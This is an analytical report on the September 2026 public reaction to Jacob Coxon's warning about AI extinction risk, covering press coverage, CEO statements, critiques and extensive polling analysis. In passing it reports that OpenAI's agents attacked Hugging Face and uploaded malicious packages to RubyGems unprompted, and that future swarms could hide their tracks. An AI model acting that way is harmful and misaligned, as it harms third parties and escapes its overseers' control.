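Newton's column implies that Coxon posted on Monday 7 September, but Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the date as Tuesday the 8th. The post's web address confirms Tuesday, because it includes an ID number in which X encodes the time of posting. Coxon's ID number corresponds to 5.04 p.m. on Tuesday in California, just after midnight UTC on the 9th.

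In seven posts, Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He said that people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to reach superintelligence first. He thought that American companies could agree to slow down, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

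Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes later, going by the ID numbers. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Newton reported that Coxon's first post had 159 million views by Thursday and Hubinger's reply had 41 million. The Associated Press wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but the number of people was probably smaller, because X counts views and one person can account for several.

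News sites reported the story within hours. About six hours after Hubinger's reply, Stanciuc (2026) covered both posts in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Axios published *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) early on Wednesday morning, Washington time, and had added an explainer on p(doom) by lunchtime. CBS News followed with *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). On the BBC's *Newsnight* that day, Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

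Some of Wednesday's coverage included sceptics. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), the Guardian's technology editor quoted Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who called Terminator scenarios a distraction from real issues.

On Thursday Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. On Friday reporters asked Donald Trump whether he had concerns about extinction. He said he had none and was concerned about what would happen "if we don't win AI". The same day OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also hit RubyGems, a widely used library of code. The researchers who found the intrusion said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

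At 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the responses from other company heads that day: Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path at 7 p.m.

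Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
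- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The second needs other companies and probably governments, and the third needs China.

Trump answered on Monday 14 September with a series of posts on his network, Truth Social. In one, he called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That day he also phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

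In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) points out that Trump put fear of AI on the same list as climate change, his impeachments and the Russia investigation. Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Four days earlier, a Republican senator was investigating OpenAI while an independent who sits with the Democrats promoted a ban.

### Which words reached the public

The specialists' claims changed as other people repeated them. Maxwell (2026) rounded Hubinger's figure down in the headline *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, though the summary kept Hubinger's view that current risks are low. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, the software developer paddo (2026) changed the deadline. Trump's version, quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), was the furthest from the original.

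| What the specialist wrote | What a wider audience read |
|---|---|
| Coxon: the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Fortune: some of them believe it could "threaten human life" by then |
| Hubinger: more than 10 per cent "within the next decade" | Maxwell: 10 per cent within ten years. paddo: over 10 per cent "this decade" |
| Amodei: a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Berkowitz: an example of "doom scenarios" |
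| Amodei: pacing "does not mean halting model training" | Berkowitz: the chief executives "hit the brakes" |
| Coxon: "superhuman systems" that can "acquire real power and resources" | RTL Today, quoting Trump: "Robots will be marching into our Cities" |

Coxon's decade ends around 2030 and Hubinger's in 2036. Coxon also gave no probability, saying only that people believe extinction "could" happen. A reader who combines the two posts gets a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2030, which neither of them wrote.

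Berkowitz, by contrast, uses "doom" for a hijacked internet, which would be a disaster that nearly everyone would survive. Amodei did not mention extinction when he gave his reasons for slowing down, but a reader who had spent the week reading headlines about killing all humans could easily assume he was confirming them.

News coverage dropped most of the technical vocabulary. The Associated Press turned "pretraining research" into "research" and left out Coxon's question about starting "a superintelligent RL run" (a round of reinforcement learning). It also left out his optimism about cooperation between American companies. The term "pacing" spread further, from the employees' statement in July to Amodei's title and then to Altman's post, though journalists mostly translated it as slowing down.

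The popular wording, "kill all humans", has one meaning, and in that respect it was more exact than the specialists' usual term, "existential risk", which can include futures in which everybody survives. Hubinger also tied his figure to a specific event and date, which most p(doom) estimates lack. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert praised him for this but complained that people who discuss existential risk often mean very different things. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks that risks such as AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure deserve serious debate.

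### Why this post and not an earlier one

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million views, based on paddo's figure that Coxon's drew 28 times as many. In February 2026, a safety researcher who was distressed about the pace of progress left Anthropic to study poetry. Newton recalls that this departure caused only a "minor stir".

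Lambert argues that earlier warnings hadn't caught on because the audience wasn't ready for them, and that events in 2026 changed that. He names the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The timing fits, since Leike's resignation and the one in February came before both events. But the summer's events can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI posts of the previous weekend reached the same audience, came from more senior people and covered much the same themes, yet drew no comparable reaction.

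A second possibility is that people believe a warning more when the speaker has given something up to make it. Winnerman (2026), in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, a partisan newsletter, says that Coxon gave up stock options in a company that might soon go public. This could help explain why his post did better than OpenAI's, whose writers kept their jobs. It doesn't explain why his did better than other resignations, because those researchers had given up jobs too. It also doesn't explain how Hubinger, who gave up nothing, got 41 million views.

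The message was also short and frightening, and Lambert thinks fear is the story people find hardest to ignore. But blunt warnings had failed before. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger guessed that if a model thought it could kill us, "it just murders us". A year before Coxon's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Amodei also took Coxon's side, saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and his rivals endorsed his essay. These statements probably kept the story going, but they came too late to explain the post's reach. Coxon's first post had 159 million views by Thursday and 169 million by Sunday, so only about 6 per cent of those views came in the days around the chief executives' statements. Hubinger's agreement is a more likely explanation, because it came the same evening as the post, from a senior person still at the company,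 and included a number that fitted in a headline.

Some planning also went into the post. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon had asked safety campaigners to share the post, which he calls normal practice, but he thinks nobody involved expected it to spread so far.

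The comparisons suggest that Coxon's post spread because of the summer's incidents combined with Hubinger's quick confirmation. They are rough, because each earlier warning differed from Coxon's in several ways and luck plays a large part in which posts go viral. X could help narrow down the explanation by publishing hourly view counts. If views climbed sharply after Hubinger's reply, the reply mattered, but if they were already climbing as fast before it, the spread was due to the post itself or the people who had agreed to share it.

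### The charge that the story serves the industry

Critics had for years accused AI companies of marketing through fear, and the events of September gave them new material. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department, called "existential risk". On this view, a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and safety rules protect the companies that can afford to comply with them. David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that favour the companies they are meant to restrain) or an "election-season psyop".

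Trump made a different argument, which undercuts Sacks's. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A company that wants to capture its regulator expects the rules to help it, so both men could be right only if the leaders had misjudged their own interests. Berkowitz suggests a more ordinary motive. The midterm elections were 51 days away and some legislators were eager to act, so volunteering for restraint may have been the industry's best chance of avoiding a crackdown on terms set by others.

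Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes the strongest version of the case. It argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. Journalists then assume that the people who make the technology must know best about its consequences. This argument doesn't require anyone to be lying, because companies don't have to invent a scare if the public already treats their employees as prophets, and Ball suspects that the employees have come to believe the myth themselves. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

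Ball is right that building a model and forecasting the fate of humanity are different skills. A pretraining researcher knows how fast models are improving, but has no special knowledge of how governments would respond to an attack. Lambert, who is much closer to the field, also thinks that life inside the companies distorts people's forecasts. Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story is weaker. He himself mentions Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and neither man ran an AI company. Yudkowsky's circle was arguing about doom on LessWrong long before ChatGPT existed. The industry adopted an existing fear, gave it a much bigger platform, and may well profit from it.

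### Present harms, and an irresponsible tone

In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) objects more to what the press ignored than to who was speaking. He argues that American regulators no longer function, so little stops companies from using automation to deny people health care or weaken unions. He notes that words such as "corruption" and "deregulation" hardly appeared in the coverage. His point matters even to people who fear extinction, because any limit on superintelligence would need a working regulator to enforce it.

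However, Bode gave no count of the missing words, and part of his criticism is aimed at a claim the researchers did not make. He says that Coxon believes software could soon "gain full human-level awareness", but neither Coxon's thread nor Hubinger's reply contains that claim. An agent can break into a company's computers without being aware of anything. Bode may have linked awareness with danger, as many people do. Most members of the public surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous.

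Whether extinction talk drew attention away from regulation is also uncertain. That week, the talk led to calls in Congress for more regulation, and Hawley's investigation concerned an attack that had already happened. Several research teams have tested the distraction argument in experiments on readers.

Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, accepts that the people sounding the alarm may be sincere and well-intentioned, but calls the way they talk "ridiculous and irresponsible". He worries about people too busy with jobs and families to follow AI, who hear that an expert expects extinction but not how often such experts have been wrong. For example, in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a primitive model by today's standards, was too dangerous to release. Sharp would treat AI researchers as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong".

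Sharp also describes obstacles that the week's headlines left out. Bioweapons are very hard to make in practice, launching a nuclear missile takes several people, and most large companies and banks keep backups that are disconnected from any network. These facts are useful because anyone can check them. But they apply only to particular routes to disaster, and neither Coxon nor Hubinger specified a route in his post. That is part of Sharp's complaint, since nobody can refute a fear that vague, but the vagueness also means his list can't show the fear is unfounded. A false alarm like the one over GPT-2 is a reason to trust a forecaster less, though OpenAI's worry in 2019 was misuse rather than extinction.

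In the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle replied to people who dismiss the risk. He compared the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because someone who sees one in the kitchen can assume there are more. He cited Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the METR report, who felt the Hugging Face attack was "more than 50%" of the way to a full AI takeover. She was not sure people would get such a clear warning again, because later swarms could hide their tracks better.

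Futrelle's list is good evidence against the claim that loss of control is imaginary, since the agents did attack a real company without being asked to. It is weaker evidence against Ball and Sharp, who doubt the step from loss of control to extinction. The damage was small, and Sharp points to an argument that the agents' behaviour was less spontaneous than the reports suggested. Cotra's percentage is a judgement about how far along a path the world is, and the last part could be the hardest.

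### Whether the speakers meant it

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but that denial is weak evidence because a marketer would also make it. Hubinger's record is better evidence of sincerity because he was saying much the same thing in 2022, before Claude existed, when it could not have been marketing for Claude. Lambert, who rejects their forecasts, says that Coxon acted in good faith and that a substantial group of employees at the leading companies hold similar views.

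Coxon also described executives and senior researchers who choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. If extinction talk were mainly a sales technique, they would do the opposite. This is one person's account of private conversations. Coxon gave a similar account to the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that Saturday, saying that colleagues were "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at rural property. The public was less sure, with about half of Americans in a Politico poll that week saying they thought the AI leaders issuing warnings believed them.

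The evidence of sincerity is strong for the two researchers and weaker for the companies. A chief executive can be frightened and also notice that an essay about responsibility will look good before a share sale. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reported that the company was worth $965 billion and preparing for such a sale. Altman, however, said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do, which would be an expensive delay if the aim were only publicity.

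Sacks's dare is a fair test of the companies' motives, whatever his own. A company loses little by talking about slowing down, but it could lose a great deal by delaying a model while competitors release theirs. The only step Anthropic took by itself on 12 September was to let in outside evaluators, which risked less than delaying a model would. Four days later, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the companies would find it harder to put their agreement into practice.

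## Why polls on AI extinction range from 27 to 73 per cent

In a survey for the news outlet Politico, taken within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation post, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of adults were concerned about human survival. Yet in early summer only 27 per cent of voters had called extinction from AI likely, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

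The pollsters asked three different questions, so these three figures don't show that fear almost tripled in four months.

### The questions side by side

The Politico results below come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, while the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) asked a smaller sample how likely extinction was within a set time. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people picked the most likely causes of extinction from a list.

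| Poll | Sample | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | How likely AI is to cause extinction in the next 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Same poll | Same | The same for the next 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
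| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 citizens | Up to three things "most likely to cause human extinction" | 16% picked robots or AI |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How big the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

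Two other large surveys from 2026 often come up in the same discussions but measured something else. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which could mean anything from hacking a bank account to causing human extinction. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers AI's expected effects on the country, jobs and children, but has no question about extinction.

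### What the margin of error covers

Every poll has sampling error, because a different random sample would have given a slightly different answer. If p is the share who give some answer and n is the number of people in the sample, the usual margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin of error is largest when p is one half, so pollsters normally publish the largest margin. For Politico's 2,064 respondents, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/2,064) = 0.0216, or 2.2 percentage points, which matches the published margin. If the pollster drew many random samples, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 2.2 points of the true share.

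In practice the error is larger because pollsters weight their samples, counting some people more heavily than others. In May, CBS News (2026) and YouGov also interviewed 2,064 adults, but published a margin of error of 2.7 points, presumably because they allowed for the weighting. A simple random sample of about 1,300 people would have the same margin.

A common rule of thumb is to multiply the simple margin of error by √(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of weights that average 1. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, s was 0.851 and the simple margin for 1,128 people was 2.9 points. Multiplying by 1.31 gives 3.8 points, the margin YouGov printed.

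The formula also leaves out any bias in who takes part. YouGov draws on an opt-in panel, and volunteers may differ from other people in ways that weighting doesn't correct. The Argument's poll covered only registered voters. But none of this could plausibly produce a gap of 46 points. If a quarter of adults were unregistered and all of them thought extinction likely, The Argument's figure for all adults would still rise only to about 45 per cent.

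### How one opinion gives three answers

Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity would not call extinction likely, but they could easily call the risk moderate and would almost certainly say they are concerned. This person counts as calm in The Argument's poll and as worried in the other two.

Differently worded polls can produce different figures even when nobody's beliefs have changed. As a made-up example, suppose people call extinction likely when they put its chance above 50 per cent, call the risk at least moderate above 5 per cent, and feel concerned above 2 per cent. If 27 per cent of people put the chance above 50 per cent, another 36 per cent put it between 5 and 50, and another 10 per cent put it between 2 and 5, the three polls will come out at 27, 63 and 73 per cent.

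Politico's breakdown fits this explanation. Seventeen per cent of respondents said it was "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. Those who answered "almost certain" must also think extinction likely, and some of those who answered "significant" probably do too. That would put the share who think it likely between 17 and 37 per cent, and The Argument's 27 per cent is the midpoint.

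News sites lost these distinctions. Respondents had judged the size of a risk, but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported their answers as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported them as terror. Neither headline would have a majority without the 26 per cent who chose "moderate", an unlikely answer from someone who is terrified.

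"Concerned" is harder to interpret than "likely". Rethink Priorities pointed out that someone might use it to mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that the thought of it keeps them awake. In its own survey, it therefore asked about daily worry separately, and 72 per cent of Americans worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. In the same month, YouGov found 46 per cent concerned about the end of the human race.

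A time limit makes an even bigger difference. When YouGov set no time limit in 2023, 44 per cent thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Rethink Priorities got 22 per cent with a limit of 50 years and 9 per cent with a limit of 10. Because Rethink Priorities used a different panel and slightly different answer options from YouGov, the drop from 44 to 22 is only a rough guide to the effect of a time limit. The drop from 22 to 9 is better evidence, because the questions went to the same sample and differed only in the time limit. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk covered only the next ten years, but September's big polls had no time limit.

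Polls also find high figures for other disasters. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 70 per cent thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 67 per cent said this of a world war and 62 per cent of an act of God. People can hardly expect humanity to be wiped out in several different ways, so "somewhat likely" probably means something closer to "it could happen". People were much less likely to name AI when they had to choose between causes. Only 4 per cent of Rethink Priorities' sample named it as the single most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42 per cent for nuclear war. In YouGov's August 2025 list, where people could pick three, AI came fifth, behind nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid.

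Pollsters can also raise a figure by adding a condition. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for a campaign group, half thought significant harm to humanity was very likely "without proper safeguards". A person who expects good safeguards could give that answer without thinking such harm is likely. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially" has a similar effect, since many things could potentially threaten human survival.

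The answers a poll offers also affect its results, even on a milder subject than extinction. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39 per cent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good. In March, Quinnipiac had found that 55 per cent expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup offered a third answer, equal harm and good, which 52 per cent chose. Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose between more harm and more good, or give no opinion.

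### Pace and trust in AI leaders

Questions about the speed of AI development have produced more consistent answers, and most Americans want it slower. In a September poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many to protecting workers, Labow wrote for the polling centre that ran the survey (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

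The share of people who want to stop AI development depends on whether a poll also lets them choose to slow it. Politico offered a choice between pausing development, because AI is "good enough", and continuing it for its benefits. Forty-eight per cent chose the pause and 31 per cent wanted to continue. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Some of the people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if they could. CBS News also concluded that Americans want to slow development rather than stop it.

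In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 per cent of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 per cent had not much, and only 3 per cent had a lot. Trust in businesses in general was only slightly higher in Gallup's survey, where 27 per cent of Americans trusted them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025.

Distrust did not stop people from believing that the leaders' warnings were sincere. About half of Politico's respondents thought they were, while 26 per cent saw them as a way to make AI products look powerful. If both polls describe the same public, at least 24 per cent of Americans (50 + 74 − 100) have little trust in these leaders and still think their warnings sincere. These views are compatible, because a person can believe that a leader sincerely fears a danger without trusting that leader to avoid it.

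### Whether September 2026 changed opinion

Pollsters can tell whether Coxon's post and the alarm that followed it changed minds only if they asked the same question before and after. Few did, and none of the September extinction figures has an exact counterpart from the spring.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from March, shares a question about harm with the September poll, which has almost the same title. In March, 55 per cent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 53 per cent in September. In both polls, 34 per cent expected more good than harm. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin for the change is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or 4.7 points, so the share expecting more harm could have fallen by nearly seven points or risen by nearly three.

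The result rules out a large general turn against AI, but it is weaker evidence about fear of extinction, because someone can come to fear for human survival and still find a chatbot useful. In March, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about AI in general, not about human survival, and 80 per cent were concerned, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. In September, 38 per cent were also very concerned about human survival. Perhaps many people have one general level of concern about AI and report it whichever danger the interviewer mentions.

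Opinion had shifted more before the alarm than after it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. A similar measure from Gallup rose from 31 to 39 per cent over about a year, almost back to its 2023 level.

In April 2023, 46 per cent of people YouGov surveyed were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and 43 per cent were that November (YouGov, 2023). The share was 36 per cent in a survey with the same wording at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and 43 per cent again when YouGov asked in June 2025. Concern had therefore moved up and down by several points well before anyone at Anthropic resigned, so a single reading a few points higher after September would prove little.

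The newest figures in this series come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Since 2023, the share who are concerned has risen from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals, while among conservatives it has gone from 45 to 44 per cent. Even with only 300 liberals in a sample, the margin of error after weighting would be about 7 points, so a rise of 19 points is very unlikely to be chance. The timing of the rise is much less clear. The number in the article's web address falls between those for polls that YouGov ran on 28–31 August and 18–21 September, so the article probably appeared in September, but the interviews could have taken place before or after Coxon's post. And because the comparison is with 2023, most of the rise could have happened at any point in three years.

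The Annenberg survey gives a good baseline from before the September alarm. Its researchers interviewed mostly the same people from a probability panel twice, in February–March and June–July 2026. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years went from 42 to 39 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change from −7.2 to +2.4 points. A third wave with the same questions would test the alarm's effect much better than any of the polls taken in September.

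Over a longer period, the biggest change came in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT, but the first big wave of public warnings also came in 2023, and the Pew question can't separate their effects. Since 2023 the overall share has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent, but among adults under 30 it fell slightly in 2024 and then rose from 39 to 55 per cent in two years.

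Careless comparisons of polls on the pace of AI can mislead. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71 per cent held this view in May, while September's poll found 64 per cent. The polls came from different organisations, so the lower figure does not show that the warnings reassured people. Most Americans, though, already thought AI was moving too fast before Dario Amodei and his rivals said so.

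There are some signs that worry has risen more recently. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports interviews from 18–21 September, about ten days after the post. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after that month's warnings, suggests a similar shift in Britain. Both headlines concern AI's risks or impact in general, so they don't show that more people expect extinction. There is far less polling on extinction outside the United States, and the American percentages shouldn't stand in for world opinion.

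The evidence is compatible with a modest rise in general worry in September, but not with a large share of the public suddenly changing their minds. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent and Politico's 63 per cent mostly reflect how people answer a broad question about a danger in the news.

### Democrats and Republicans move apart

Until recently, party made little difference to how Americans saw this danger. Conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals in 2023. When YouGov asked people in August 2025 to choose up to three threats from a list, 18 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats picked AI. The gap partly reflects the limit of three, since 56 per cent of Democrats used a choice on climate change and only 12 per cent of Republicans did. A Clearer Thinking study with data from October 2025 found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI.

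By early 2026 a gap had opened between Democrats and Republicans. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026, and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. Overall confidence hardly changed, so a poll that published only the total would have missed the shifts within each party.

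The Rutgers figures show that the parties had begun to diverge before Coxon's post and before Donald Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September. Trump wrote that on the second day of Politico's three-day poll, and many respondents had probably already answered. In that poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, compared with 60 per cent of Trump's. In YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The wider gap could be a response to the president's posts. It could also come from YouGov's stricter answer option, because Democrats and Republicans can agree that a risk exists but disagree about whether it is "very serious".

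None of these polls tested why the parties diverged. Trump has embraced AI as an economic priority, and people often take their lead from politicians they support or oppose. This would explain why Republicans gained confidence while Democrats lost it, which a frightening event alone would not. The parties differ much less on what to do. According to Rutgers, 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation, and in Politico's poll even Trump's voters preferred a pause, with 44 per cent in favour.

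### Why hardly anyone names AI as a top issue

Salience is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, and in The Argument's poll it was low for AI. Only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and 25 per cent thought extinction likely but left AI off their list.

About 2 per cent of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI as a leading issue. That is roughly one in fourteen of the 27 per cent who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. These rates are rough because the published figures are rounded, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made people hardly more likely to call it a leading issue.

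Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which overstates the result. A voter limited to two choices may care a good deal about whatever comes third. But the result still needs an explanation, since a disaster that kills everyone would presumably undo progress on the first two.

The simplest explanation is that many people have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. Rethink Priorities warned of such "pseudo-opinions", and its figure fell from 22 to 9 per cent with a shorter deadline, which fits a belief about a distant, hazy future. Jain similarly argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they don't see AI's effects in their own lives.

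Other results suggest that people are not answering at random. When Annenberg asked the same people about AI's impact on the country twice, four months apart, the correlation between their answers was 0.64, so most had at least a fairly stable attitude towards AI. Concern is also not strongest among those who know least. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50 per cent of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 per cent of those who felt they knew hardly anything. In 2023, YouGov found that 63 per cent of regular users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. General attitudes may be real and stable even if belief in extinction is not, and no one has published a study that asked the same people about extinction more than once.

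Another possibility is that people feel powerless. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 67 per cent thought the government probably or certainly would not ensure that people use AI appropriately, and 78 per cent thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. Only 5 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that the people leading AI development represented their interests, though nearly half said they didn't know enough to judge. According to Ortutay and Sanders, few people think one party would handle AI better than the other. If so, even people who are frightened of AI have little reason to choose a party because of it.

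This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. People distrust the government on many issues that they still rank highly, and 86 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards even if they slow development. A pollster could test the explanation by comparing how often AI appears on the list among people who think the government can control AI and people who don't.

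The best-supported explanation is that other problems, including other problems with AI, feel more immediate. Rethink Priorities found that expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted daily worry better than expecting extinction did. In the Annenberg survey, 69 per cent expected AI to damage personal privacy, 61 per cent expected it to make children less safe online and 58 per cent expected it to hurt employment. Pew found that 71 per cent expected fewer jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. If a pollster asked Theusch for his top two issues, he might well say "jobs" without mentioning AI.

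People's fears about AI also tend to involve other people. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent of respondents said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. The poll came weeks after a very public case in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company.

AI's local effects can change opinions quickly. Between Annenberg's two waves, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 per cent, although views of AI's overall impact hardly changed. By October, the Associated Press was reporting that data centres had become a prominent issue in major midterm races.

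The Argument's poll predates the hacking incident and Coxon's post, so the 6 per cent may already be out of date. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a leading issue. Jain compared AI with abortion, where polls had shown that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it.

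## Experiments on what warnings of catastrophe do to readers

An experiment can isolate the effect of a warning by showing it to some people and not to a comparable group. The September 2026 polls can't, because many of the people polled had already seen the warnings. Researchers have run such experiments, or similar ones, since late 2022. Some measured whether readers came to think AI was more dangerous. Others asked whether AI came to mind when people thought about extinction, or whether a message would make them sign a petition. A warning may have one of these effects without the others.

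### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

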